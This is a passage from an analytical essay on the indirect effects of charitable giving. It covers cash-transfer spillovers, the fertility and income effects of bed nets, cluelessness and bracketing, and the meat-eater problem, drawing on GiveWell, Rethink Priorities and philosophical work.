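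Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2018) studied a Mexican programme that gave some villages boxes of food, others cash of similar value and others nothing. Both kinds of aid let families eat more, but the boxes also brought more food into the village. Prices fell by about 4% in villages that received food and rose very slightly in those that received cash. The effects were larger in remote villages, where traders find it harder to respond to a shortage. Food aid also hurts neighbours who grow or sell food, because it lowers prices.

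Some places show hardly any spillovers. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (2020) describes a Rwandan trial in which the share of people receiving cash or job training varied randomly between villages. The only spillover it found was that people were more likely to take up the training when more of their neighbours had been offered it.

### Where neighbours would lose

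A neighbour gains if the cash raises their income by more than it raises their cost of living. The poor non-recipients in Kenya gained $21, about 0.8% of average household spending. If protein-rich food made up a fifth of their budget and its price rose by 6%, as it did in the Philippines, they would have needed 1.2% more income to buy the same things, so they would have lost slightly. Better-off neighbours, who gained $412, would still have had a large net gain.

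Three conditions therefore make harm to neighbours more likely:

- The market is remote, so outside traders don't bring in more goods when prices rise.
- Local producers have no idle capacity. A miller can serve more customers today, but a farmer can't quickly produce more eggs.
- Many households get cash, but a substantial number don't.

The Kenyan villages met the last condition but not the others. They were in a densely populated area on a main road, and most of the extra sales were in shops and small manufacturing. Prices rose slightly more in markets with worse access, but the average increase was only 0.17%.

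As with carbon leakage through fuel prices, higher food prices can at most cancel the recipients' gain in food. Even if the supply of eggs is fixed, each extra egg a recipient eats leaves only one fewer for somebody else. But r for health could exceed 1 if the children who lose food are harmed more than the recipients' children benefit.

When a larger share of households receives cash, prices rise more, but fewer people face the higher prices without extra money. Suppose stunting rises by 11 percentage points among children in households without cash. If half of all children live in recipient households, stunting among those children must fall by 11 points to keep the total number of stunted children unchanged. If 80% do, a fall of 2.75 points is enough. If only 10% do, prices would probably barely rise.

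Cash transfers are most likely to worsen child nutrition overall in an isolated area where roughly half the households get cash, food supply is slow to respond to demand, and the recipients' children were already fairly well fed. Giving cash to every household would protect most of the neighbours, though people in the next village might still face higher prices.

### How GiveWell changed its estimate

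GiveWell once reviewed five trials of cash transfers in very poor parts of sub-Saharan Africa and added a small negative spillover to its model. After the larger Kenya experiment, it changed the spillover to positive. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that the programme is three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell had previously thought.

Spillovers account for only part of that increase. GiveWell's estimate for a $1 million donation in Rwanda breaks down as follows, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

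| Benefit | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Recipients' higher consumption | 5,736 |
| Non-recipients' higher consumption | 3,630 |
| Fewer child deaths | 837 |
| Other benefits, minus downsides | 818 |

The total is about 3.3 times the old estimate. Without the spillovers to non-recipients it would be about 2.2 times, so they account for roughly half of the increase. If we count only these spillovers and the recipients' consumption, r is about −0.6, where the negative sign means that the side effect adds to the benefit. Across GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the spillovers, r is between about −0.06 and −1.

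At face value, the Kenya results imply spillovers worth about 180% of the recipients' own gain. GiveWell reduced this to 60–70% because the estimates were imprecise and surprisingly large, didn't fit earlier GiveDirectly studies, and might not apply in poorer, more remote places. It also halved the estimated effect on child deaths. GiveWell describes its spillover adjustments as speculative.

Even the reduced figure may be too high. In newer work, Baseler and colleagues found that average spillovers on consumption and assets were negligible across the experiments they studied. If that is true of GiveDirectly's programme, the estimate for Rwanda would fall to about 2.2 times the old one, and the programme would still do much more good than harm. Cash transfers therefore support only part of the parity argument's first premise. Their indirect effects can be as large as the direct ones, but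 the best evidence suggests they are usually positive or small.

The revision did not lead GiveWell to fund the programme. *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (GiveWell, 2024) explains that the programmes GiveWell already supported were still at least twice as cost-effective.

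## Population, economic growth and the long-run effects of saving lives

Cash transfers mostly affect neighbours within a few years, but a bed net that saves a two-year-old can affect other people for much longer, because the child may grow up, work and have children. In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and some people still worry that saving lives leaves everyone else poorer. How serious this is depends on how many fewer births there are when more children survive, and on how extra people affect incomes. Researchers have estimated both, but a donor can't determine from any estimate whether a larger population is good or bad.

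### How parents respond when more children survive

A couple who want three children and lose one may have another. Other parents have extra children because they expect some to die and will need support in old age. Breastfeeding also suppresses ovulation, so a woman who stops because her baby has died can conceive again sooner.

If parents rely on their children for support in old age, better child survival could even make a population shrink. Suppose each child has a 70% chance of reaching adulthood, and a couple want at least a 95% chance that at least one will. They need three children, of whom 2.1 survive on average. If the chance of survival rises to 90%, they need only two, of whom 1.8 survive on average.

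In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, a review for GiveWell, Roodman (2014) concluded that parents rarely forgo more than one birth for each death averted. Where couples plan their families and have about two children, they forgo close to one birth per death averted. In the few countries where couples seemed not to limit births much, such as Niger and Mali, Roodman thought a figure of 0.5 or 0.33 was more plausible, mainly because of breastfeeding.

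| Deaths averted to births forgone | Deaths averted | Births forgone | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1:0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1:0.33 | 100 | 33 | 67 |

Simple comparisons suggest a much larger response. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, while the number of children a woman lost before age 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.2. At face value, parents had about two fewer births for every death averted. Comparing countries in 1990 gives about four fewer births per death averted.

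Roodman doubts that these ratios show cause and effect, since few families would have four extra children because they lost one. Better schooling, jobs for women and contraception also reduced births. Lower fertility itself reduces child deaths per woman, even if each child's risk stays the same, because each woman has fewer children who could die.

The same doubt applies to some more recent figures. *Generating and capitalizing on the demographic dividend potential in sub-Saharan Africa*, a systematic review, cites studies in which child mortality fell by 50 and fertility fell by 0.5 to 0.9. If the units are deaths per 1,000 births and births per woman, a woman with five births would lose 0.25 fewer children on average, so parents would forgo two to four births for each death averted. The review notes that researchers disagree about which change causes the other.

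In *The effect of antimalarial campaigns on child mortality and fertility*, Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2019) estimated the effects of bed nets from their rapid spread across sub-Saharan Africa since the mid-2000s. Child deaths fell, but fertility rose in the short run, even though people wanted fewer children and used more contraception. The researchers found signs that better health had made people more fertile and more sexually active. If the rise in fertility lasted, averting 100 deaths would add more than 100 people to the population. But a short-run rise may also mean that women are having the same number of children earlier.

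In the United States, by contrast, women had fewer children after a medical innovation sharply reduced child deaths. Bhalotra, Venkataramani and Walther (2018), in *Fertility and Labor Market Responses to Reductions in Mortality*, found that women also started families later and more remained childless. One explanation is that a woman who expects her children to survive needs less time to have the family she wants, so she can spend longer working first. This explanation may not apply in rural Niger, where women have fewer jobs to choose from.

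*Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) finds that family institutions, such as marriage and inheritance rules, can also restrict how much fertility changes as countries develop. Access to contraception may matter less than one would expect. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Burkina Faso in which making contraception free barely changed the number of births.

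For a bednet programme in a high-fertility African country, I would guess that parents forgo between zero and half a birth per death averted in the first few years, and more later as they come to want smaller families. The programme would then increase the population somewhat. Where couples already plan for two children, the population would barely change.

### What extra people do to incomes

Healthier people can work more and learn more at school, but a larger population leaves each person with less land and machinery to work with. Comparing healthy and unhealthy countries can't show which effect is larger, because rich countries can afford better health care.

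Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, looked for health gains that did not result from a country's own economic growth. From the 1940s, penicillin, the insecticide DDT and other inventions spread around the world and quickly reduced deaths from infectious diseases. Countries with more malaria or tuberculosis in 1940 had more to gain. For each of 47 countries, they added up the 1940 death rates from 15 diseases, counting a disease's rate as zero once a global remedy existed. They used changes in this "predicted mortality" to isolate the part of the rise in life expectancy that came from the new remedies.

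Over 40 to 60 years, each 1% increase in life expectancy raised population by 1.7 to 2%. At that rate, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 would roughly double the population. Longer lives alone would eventually make the population only 50% larger, so the number of births must have risen too, probably because more girls lived to become mothers. Total output did not rise significantly, and income per person fell relative to countries with smaller health gains.

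Their model shows why the effect on income could be positive or negative. Let a be labour's share of output, g the gain in each worker's productivity and p the increase in population, where g and p are percentages per 1% rise in life expectancy. While the amount of land and machinery stays fixed,

change in income per person = a × g − (1 − a) × p

Later, people build more machines and only land stays scarce. If k is capital's share of output and l is land's share, the formula becomes

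change in income per person = (a × g − l × p) ÷ (1 − k)

Suppose g is 0.5, p is 1.7 and labour's share is 0.6.

| Situation | Capital's share | Land's share | Change in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and machinery fixed | any | any | −0.38% |
| More machinery, mostly industry | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.19% |
| More machinery, mostly farming | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.23% |

The same health improvement can therefore make an industrial country richer and a farming country poorer. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the health gains greatly benefited the people who lived longer, even where income per person didn't rise.

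#### The objection about health in 1940

*Disease and Development Revisited* (Bloom, Canning and Fink, 2013) argues that Acemoglu and Johnson compared two groups of countries that would have grown at different rates anyway. Countries with poor health in 1940 gained most from the new drugs, but their workers had also been sick as children. Childhood illness can harm schooling and physical development, so it may reduce output for decades. These countries might have grown slowly because of this earlier illness, despite their health gains.

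The effect of health gains on income is difficult to separate from the effect of initial health, because the lower a country's life expectancy was in 1940, the more it later rose (correlation −0.97). When Bloom and colleagues controlled for life expectancy in 1940, predicted mortality explained almost none of the remaining variation in health gains, so they could no longer use it to estimate the effect on income. A simpler regression with the same control gave a positive effect. The 2009 version of *Disease and Development Revisited* concluded that better health appeared to have raised incomes, but by 2013 Bloom and colleagues said that their models did not conclusively show this.

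In a second paper, *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) replied with further tests. They controlled for life expectancy in 1900, which is less closely tied to predicted mortality than life expectancy in 1940. They also estimated their critics' equation by a different method. The table gives the percentage change in income per person for a 1% rise in life expectancy, with standard errors in brackets.

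| Method | 1940–1980 | 1940–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original approach | −1.31 (0.46) | −1.39 (0.36) |
| Controlling for life expectancy in 1900 | −0.10 (0.42) | −0.93 (0.49) |
| The critics' equation | −1.26 (0.80) | −1.55 (0.64) |

Another test assumed that the long-run benefit of better health arrives with a delay, and took its size from studies of individuals. Those studies imply that raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 years increases income per person by 15%, or at most 25%. The estimated effect was still not positive.

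The reply is good evidence against claims that better health causes a large economic boom, such as Gallup and Sachs's claim that ending malaria could add up to 2.6 percentage points a year to African growth. It is weaker evidence that better health makes people poorer, because the estimate of −0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to +0.73. For a rise in life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, that interval runs from a 31% fall in income to a 34% increase.

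A net programme also differs from the changes of the 1940s, which saved people of all ages from many diseases. Nets prevent many more cases of illness than deaths. A reader commenting on GiveWell's *David Roodman's draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection* pointed out that there are hundreds of malaria episodes for each death, and guessed that the productivity gained by avoiding those episodes would outweigh any harm from a larger population.

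#### How large the loss could be for one life saved

GiveWell values averting the death of a child under five at 116 units and doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1 unit, which allows a rough calculation of r. Suppose the child joins a population of a million, with land and machinery fixed and a labour share of 0.6. The population grows by 0.0001% and everyone's income falls by 0.00004%, a total loss of about 0.6 units a year. The total is the same for a population of any size, because each person's loss shrinks in proportion to the number of people.

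If this goes on for 60 years, the total loss is 35 units, so r is about 0.3. If people build more machinery and land's share of output is 0.1, r is about 0.1. Both figures halve if parents have, on average, one fewer birth for every two children saved. Under the most pessimistic of these assumptions, r would reach 1 only if the population stayed one person larger for about 200 years. These estimates leave out pollution, new ideas and the productivity gained from less illness, but they suggest that lower incomes alone won't make nets do more harm than good within a lifetime.

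### Whether a larger population is good

People who agreed that nets add 50 people for every 100 deaths averted could still disagree about whether the added people are a benefit. Some of this disagreement is about facts. In the same comments on GiveWell's blog, the reader argued that faster population growth in poor countries leaves families with smaller plots of land and less firewood and water. Holden Karnofsky replied that more people can share the cost of public goods, invent useful things, and send money home if they emigrate. He thought the world as a whole was better off than it would have been with slower population growth.

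The value of r also depends on moral views. Total utilitarianism adds up the welfare in every life, so a happy person who is never born counts as a loss. If parents forgo 50 births when 100 children are saved, and all these lives would be equally good, the forgone births offset half the value of the lives saved, and r is 0.5. If they forgo 100 births, r is 1, and the main benefit left is that families avoid illness and grief. Someone who thinks that never being conceived harms nobody would put r at 0 in both cases. Under average utilitarianism, the answer depends on whether the extra people raise or lower average welfare.

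A 1:1 offset is therefore reassuring to someone who fears overpopulation, but bad news for a total utilitarian. Better fertility data would not narrow their disagreement. The question also gets harder over longer periods, because extra people have descendants, who might speed up technological progress or use up resources.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when effects we can't foresee should influence a decision. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes exactly when some couples conceive. Different children are therefore born, and one of them might be a dictator a century from now.

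An act's unpredictable effects won't simply fade or cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will typically be around 100 in either direction. For an act such as helping an old lady, the effects nobody can predict almost certainly outweigh the foreseeable ones.

Greaves thinks the unforeseeable effects of helping a woman don't prevent us from deciding whether to help, because for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. These effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the decision depends only on the immediate benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

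The philosopher James Lenman objects to the principle behind this reasoning, that we should assign equal probabilities when we have no more reason to expect one outcome than another, because it can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could give "red" a probability of one half (red or not red) or a much smaller one (red, blue, green and so on). Greaves replies that these contradictions rule out using the principle everywhere, but not in cases as clearly symmetrical as the old lady's. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would also have trouble interpreting medical trials.

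Complex cluelessness is different because the reasons on each side are real and don't mirror each other. It arises in a choice between two acts when:

1. Some reasons suggest that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better.
2. Other reasons suggest that those of the other act would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

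Greaves's main example is a donation for bed nets. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Nets paid for by foreigners might also weaken the pressure on governments to run good health services. The arguments about overpopulation have no exact counterparts on the other side, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out.

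The same conditions hold when a government decides whether to go to war or a couple decide whether to have children. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Greaves suggests that either it is a mistake to be paralysed about charity too, or the three conditions don't fully explain why charity feels different. This somewhat supports the parity argument's second premise, since people accept deep uncertainty in many parts of life. But Greaves also says that many people give less to charity, or nothing, because they can't tell whether it does good overall.

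### When beliefs cover a range

Imprecise credences are one way to describe complex cluelessness. Suppose buying a net has a direct benefit of +1, and the expected value of its long-run effects ranges from −3 to +3, depending on which of several reasonable probability functions we use. The offset ratio r then also runs from −3 to +3, and the total expected value runs from −2 to +4. Buying the net is better than doing nothing under some of these functions and worse under others, so its expected value has no clear sign.

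As in DiGiovanni's example of AI control, taking the midpoint would be arbitrary, because we have no grounds for choosing weights.

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do in this position. Under a permissive rule, an act is acceptable unless an alternative is better on every function, so both buying the net and doing nothing are acceptable. Under a strict rule, an act is unacceptable if an alternative is better on even one function, so neither is acceptable. Greaves tentatively prefers a third rule, under which it is indeterminate whether either act is acceptable. This rule seems to best explain why such choices feel uncomfortable, while the other two make them look like a choice between identical cans of soup.

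If long-run effects count and imprecise credences are the right way to think about them, the case of bed nets supports the parity argument's first premise. This support comes from a model of belief rather than any measured harm. The measurable effects on births and incomes are probably too small to outweigh the benefit within a lifetime.

### Insisting on a best guess

The simplest response is to choose one probability function anyway. A donor who thinks the long-run effects have an expected value of −0.5 gets a total of +0.5 and should buy the net. Greaves allows that this response may be right. Defenders of precise probabilities point out that forecasters often beat chance on political questions they know little about, so rough numbers can be informative.

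They also object, with good reason, that imprecise credences can be very hard to narrow. Suppose you start with a set of probability functions that covers every possible view of how biased a coin is. However many times the coin lands heads, some function in the set initially favoured tails so strongly that it still makes tails the likelier result on the next toss. If one such function can block a decision, even unlimited research on population growth may not be enough.

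The main objection to a best guess is that it can be arbitrary. In the example, a donor whose best guess moves from −0.5 to −1.5 should stop buying nets, but may be unable to say why one number is more reasonable than the other. Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes here, as they do when predicting elections or ministers' resignations, because nobody can check a forecast of how a bed net affects the year 3000.

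### Choosing long-term work instead

According to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (*Ergo*, 2025), Greaves later proposed a different response. On this view, if far-off effects matter most, donors should choose work that aims at them from the start, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. This fits longtermism, roughly the view that our actions matter most for their effects on the far future.

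Friederich thinks this gets the comparison the wrong way round. He divides the worries about bed nets according to how easily small changes in circumstances would break the link between cause and effect:

- **Ecological collapse from overpopulation.** This would follow from successful health programmes almost everywhere, so history is relevant. Since the 1960s, when some writers predicted catastrophe, life expectancy has risen and extreme poverty has fallen.
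- **Side effects where a charity works.** Researchers can check these one at a time. GiveWell looked at insecticide resistance, damage to local net markets, unfair treatment and skilled workers leaving other jobs, and found none likely to outweigh the benefit.
- **Freak events, such as saving a future dictator.** These depend on so many coincidences that they are cases of simple cluelessness.

Long-term projects are harder to check and can easily backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might make a first strike more tempting, and research on dangerous pathogens might cause a laboratory leak or help someone build a weapon. A company that races to build advanced AI before less careful rivals do might succeed before anyone knows how to make it safe. Even warning about a neglected danger can give someone the idea of causing it.

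This is a strong case against choosing long-term work as a way to escape cluelessness. Friederich's defence of bed nets is less convincing. Sixty years of progress are weak evidence about effects over centuries, and checking side effects one at a time doesn't show their total effect. Even a complete list wouldn't settle whether extra people are good. He has shown that donors can learn more about nets than about long-term projects, but not that the long-run effects of nets are small enough to ignore.

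Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill also defend longtermism against the objection that the probabilities involved are imprecise. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) consider this overconfident. They argue that even if we knew extinction would be terrible, we could still be clueless about whether a given project makes it more or less likely.

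### Bracketing

Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose bracketing, or deciding by the consequences we can assess and setting aside those we are clueless about. In the earlier example, the child under the net gains 1, while the effect on future people could be anywhere from −3 to +3. Bracketing sets aside the effect on future people, which leaves +1 and a reason to buy the net.

They also use a simplified version of an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, which compares a donation for nets with one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child at risk of malaria and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child, so the nets are better if future people are ignored. Future people lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% with the wish, but anywhere from 30%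 to 80% with the nets, because saving lives may increase the population. The wish has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The nets have an expected value of 15 at one end of the range and −60 at the other, so neither donation is clearly better.

The simplest version of the rule is applied to each person separately and excludes everyone whose gain or loss is unclear. It can favour a much worse option, because two unclear effects can have a clear total. Suppose one option gives 20 to either Ann or Ben, and nobody knows which. A second option gives 10 to whichever of them would have got nothing under the first, plus 1 to Carol. The effects on Ann and Ben are unclear, so only the effect on Carol counts and the rule favours the second option, even though its total is certain to be 11 instead of 20. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups whose combined gain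 or loss is clear. Ann, Ben and Carol form such a group, so this version favours the first option.

The main objection to bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle. In one example, Person 2's welfare depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 if the event happens | Person 2 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
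| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A ranks above B because the effect on Person 2 is unclear, which leaves only the effect on Person 1 to compare. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C ranks above A because it gives a higher total whether or not the event happens. Someone who follows this circular ranking one step at a time might accept a slightly worse version of what they already have.

Kollin and colleagues reply that people should compare whole plans. They would first drop any plan that involves choosing something clearly worse in total, and use bracketing only on the plans that remain. Here they would drop A because of C, then choose B by bracketing. This avoids the loss, but they aren't sure it is the best version of the theory. In particular, it may not always recommend gathering information that would change which effects people can assess.

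Bracketing also requires a list of who might gain or lose. This is a particular problem for bed nets because they change who is born. A future person who exists only if the donor buys the net has no welfare to compare if the donor doesn't buy it. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of people. That makes the calculation possible, but regions are an odd basis for a moral theory because the people in them are what matters.

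Bracketing sets aside only unclear effects, so it does not protect bed nets from every indirect effect. If someone could show that the people saved will eat enough meat to cause animals a loss of 2, the total would be −1 and bracketing would count against the net.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over long-term ones, because we are usually more clueless about the far future. A donor who uses bracketing to defend bed nets can't also use the parity argument to defend AI safety work that is valuable mainly for its effects on distant generations. The donor could still support work that protects people alive today, if there is good reason to think it helps them more than it harms them.

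## Effects on farmed animals and the meat-eater problem

Most people eat meat, eggs or fish, so a bed net that saves a child also adds to the demand for farmed animals. The meat-eater problem is the worry that this harms animals more than the aid helps people. The argument has three premises, with the conclusion last:

1. Saving people's lives or making them richer increases the number of farmed animals.
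2. Many of those animals have bad lives.
3. Their suffering can outweigh the benefit to the people.
4. So some aid does net harm.

The first premise is the best supported, because people consistently eat more meat as they get richer. The increase is smaller, though, if parents respond to better child survival by having fewer children. The other two premises depend on conditions on farms and on how much an animal's suffering counts.

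*Meat-eating problem*, a reference page on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their donations), traces the first explicit statement of the problem to an online post by Östman (2009), *The poor meat eater problem*. The page also cites an estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, but warns readers not to take the estimate literally.

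### The drowning stranger

*The Meat Eater Problem* (Plant, 2022) argues that two beliefs many people hold are in conflict. One is that you must rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, and the other is that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because the animals suffer. Peter Singer, the philosopher who invented the pond example, has long defended both. Plant argues that you wouldn't have to save a brutal dictator from drowning, because he would go on to do more harm than his own life is worth. By the same reasoning, if average strangers cause more suffering than happiness through the food they eat, you wouldn't have to save them either.

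Plant counts only chickens. Americans raise about five chicken-years of life for each person-year, so if a person is h times as happy as a chicken is unhappy,

r = 5 ÷ h

If people are as happy as chickens are unhappy, r is 5. Plant thinks someone could reasonably believe this, because most of people's waking hours feel only mildly good, while chickens bred for fast growth spend roughly the last fifth of their lives in chronic pain. On that assumption, r falls below 1 only if chickens' welfare counts for less than a fifth as much as ours, or if the other good things in a human life, such as friendship and knowledge, are worth more than four times as much as its happiness.

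Lab-grown meat could end the problem, but it would have to arrive soon, because a 30-year-old with 40 years left to live would cause 40 years' worth of animal suffering in eight years.

Plant argues only that someone who objects to factory farming can't dismiss the possibility that rescuing people is wrong. He also thinks the argument is much weaker in poor countries, where charities hand out bed nets, because people there eat less meat.

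### Grilo's calculation for four populations

Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, extended the calculation to fish and shrimp and applied it to China, India, Nigeria and the world as a whole. For each kind of animal,

harm = animals per person × badness of a year of its life × moral weight

Grilo's moral weights are median estimates from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Each weight is based on how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be relative to a human's, adjusted for the chance that the animal has no experiences at all. A welfare of −1 means that a year of the animal's life is bad enough to cancel out a year at close to its greatest possible happiness. The harm is measured in years of healthy human life.

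| Animal | Welfare per year | Moral weight | Harm per animal per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | −2.27 | 0.332 | 0.754 |
| Farmed fish and similar | −2.27 | 0.073 | 0.165 |
| Shrimp | −8.55 | 0.031 | 0.265 |

Grilo's text gives −7.13 for shrimp, but the method and the final results match −8.55. For fish, Grilo uses the figure for chickens in conventional farms.

The value of a year of human life is 1 minus the average loss to illness and disability, and r is the total harm divided by this value.

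| | World | China | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry per person | 3.53 | 4.33 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Farmed fish and similar per person | 14.0 | 46.4 | 6.25 | 1.08 |
| Farmed shrimp per person | 32.9 | 74.9 | 11.5 | 4.08 |
| Total harm to animals | 13.7 | 30.8 | 4.55 | 2.10 |
| Value of a human year | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.879 | 0.908 |
| r | 15.5 | 34.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

By these figures, saving an average person does net harm in the near term everywhere on the list. GiveWell had made $1.09 billion in grants affecting people in the three countries. Grilo isn't confident that the overall effect is bad, because chickens' lives might improve within decades and because having more people also means fewer wild animals, whose lives may be good or bad.

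Even if every Nigerian were in perfect health, r would fall only from 2.3 to 2.1, so human happiness can't change the sign. The next table shows how the other inputs can change it. The first two rows are Grilo's results, and the rest come from changing one or two inputs.

| Version | World | China | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo's main estimate | 15.5 | 34.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Shrimp count for nothing | 5.6 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
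| Only poultry counts | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Every animal has a welfare of −1 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Every animal has a welfare of −0.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lowest moral weights (5th percentile) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Only the moral weights can flip the sign for all four populations, though the welfare figures are enough to flip it for Nigeria. Grilo's −2.27 implies that a farmed chicken's suffering is more than twice as intense as the greatest happiness it could feel. That may be true, since extreme pain could easily be stronger than any pleasure. But if an animal's worst possible year is only as bad as its best possible year is good, r for Nigeria is 0.6 even if every farmed animal has a year that bad.

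### What aid recipients eat

Bed net recipients are usually poorer than their country's average and eat less meat. In Nigeria, r falls below 1 if recipients cause less than 43% of the average harm to animals. The threshold is 19% for India and 3% for China. In *The meat eater problem*, a 2024 online discussion, a participant who works in Uganda wrote that the 70% of people there who live in villages hardly ever buy meat, and that the meat they do eat comes from local animals.

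Another participant replied that factory farming is growing quickly in Africa, including in Uganda and poorer countries such as Burundi. A child who survives malaria today may eat factory-farmed chicken in 2060. Estimates based on current diets therefore understate the harm, unless conditions on farms improve or people switch to other foods.

Grilo instead replies that meat eating and life satisfaction both rise roughly with the logarithm of income, so poorer people may cause less harm to animals but also get less out of life, which would leave r about the same. This doesn't fit Grilo's own calculation, which values a year of human life by health instead of life satisfaction and gives Nigerians a slightly higher value than the world average. On that measure, people who eat less meat have a lower r.

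In the same discussion, four months before publishing the larger estimates, Grilo estimated that the effect reduced the value of GiveWell's top charities by only 8.7%, or an r of about 0.09. That estimate left out future growth in meat eating. Both 0.09 and 2.3 come from one person with access to much the same data, so the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the modelling.

### Whether farmed animals have bad lives

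If a chicken's life is worth living, raising more chickens is a benefit and r is negative. In *The Meat Eater Problem: Developing an EA Response*, Weathers (2016) drew on *Compassion by the Pound*, a book by two agricultural economists, to suggest that some farming systems give animals more enjoyment than suffering. But Weathers thought that farm animals' lives were bad on average, because chickens are so numerous that their welfare largely determines the average.

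Ugandan village chickens mostly live for four to nine months, wander freely and keep their beaks intact, according to the participant who works in Uganda. He put the chance that their lives are good overall at about 70%, despite disease and rough slaughter. For the poorest families, then, even the sign of the effect on animals is unclear. It becomes clearer as they move to cities and buy chicken from large farms.

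### How much a chicken counts

Rethink Priorities checked 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as signs of anxiety and the ability to unlearn a habit. It combined several models of what the traits imply and adjusted the results for the chance that each species is conscious.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
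| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

Rethink Priorities calls these figures placeholders. They rest on the assumptions that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting the first assumption might cut the weights by about two-thirds, but not much more. A two-thirds cut would lower Nigeria's r to 0.8, while India's would still be 1.7.

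In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects that the researchers had to choose the traits, the models and the chances of consciousness largely by judgment. The main model also records a trait as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo both count as "social". Nobody has studied many of these traits in some of the species, so a low score may only reflect a lack of research.

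According to a comment under Brobin's post, the published weights are close to the result of dividing each animal's neuron count by a human's and raising that ratio to the power of 0.188. A chicken has roughly 220 million neurons and a human 86 billion, which gives the chicken a weight of about 0.33. If weight were simply proportional to neurons, it would be 0.0026, so the choice of method changes the result by a factor of more than 100. Neuron counts are a poor guide too, since many neurons have nothing to do with feeling, but no experiment can show which exponent is right.

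The weights are speculative, but that isn't a reason to treat them as zero. The expected harm depends on the mean weight, and for shrimp the mean is probably well above the median because the upper end of the range is so high. With the 95th-percentile weight for shrimp, r is 45 in Nigeria and 372 for the world. A donor who takes these ranges at face value will be more worried that saving lives does harm than one who uses the medians.

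### Refusing the conclusion

In the comments on Grilo's post, a GiveWell employee writing in a personal capacity said he placed much less weight on animals than Grilo did and would reject any weight that implied saving children from dying was net negative. He admitted he had no tight philosophical defence of this position, but said he was surer of it than of any such defence.

A critic called this motivated reasoning because it works backwards from the conclusion to the premises. But people often reject a theory because it implies something they find monstrous, and strong moral convictions are some of the only evidence anyone has in ethics. The bigger problem is that the rule makes a chicken's moral weight depend on human diets. With Grilo's other figures, a set of weights low enough to pass the test in Nigeria would fail it in China, where people eat far more fish and shrimp. If Nigerians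 began to eat like the Chinese, the rule would require animals to count for less, even though nothing about the animals had changed.

It would be more consistent to keep the weights and deny that the decision to rescue someone should depend on adding up consequences. One might hold that a child's claim to help isn't weakened by what the child will later eat. Another commenter pointed out that this position requires more than rejecting utilitarianism, since many non-utilitarians also think donations shouldn't do net harm. Someone else noted that Grilo's reasoning would also apply outside charity, for example to laws that require hospitals to treat emergency patients who can't pay, though few people who find the calculation interesting would vote against such a law.

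GiveWell's founders have also differed on how much animals' lives matter. Karnofsky once wrote on GiveWell's blog that Elie Hassenfeld valued them far less than he did. Grilo complains that GiveWell's models include adjustments as small as 1% but none for effects on farmed animals, and asks GiveWell to explain why. That request is reasonable however much weight animals should get.

### Giving to animal charities instead

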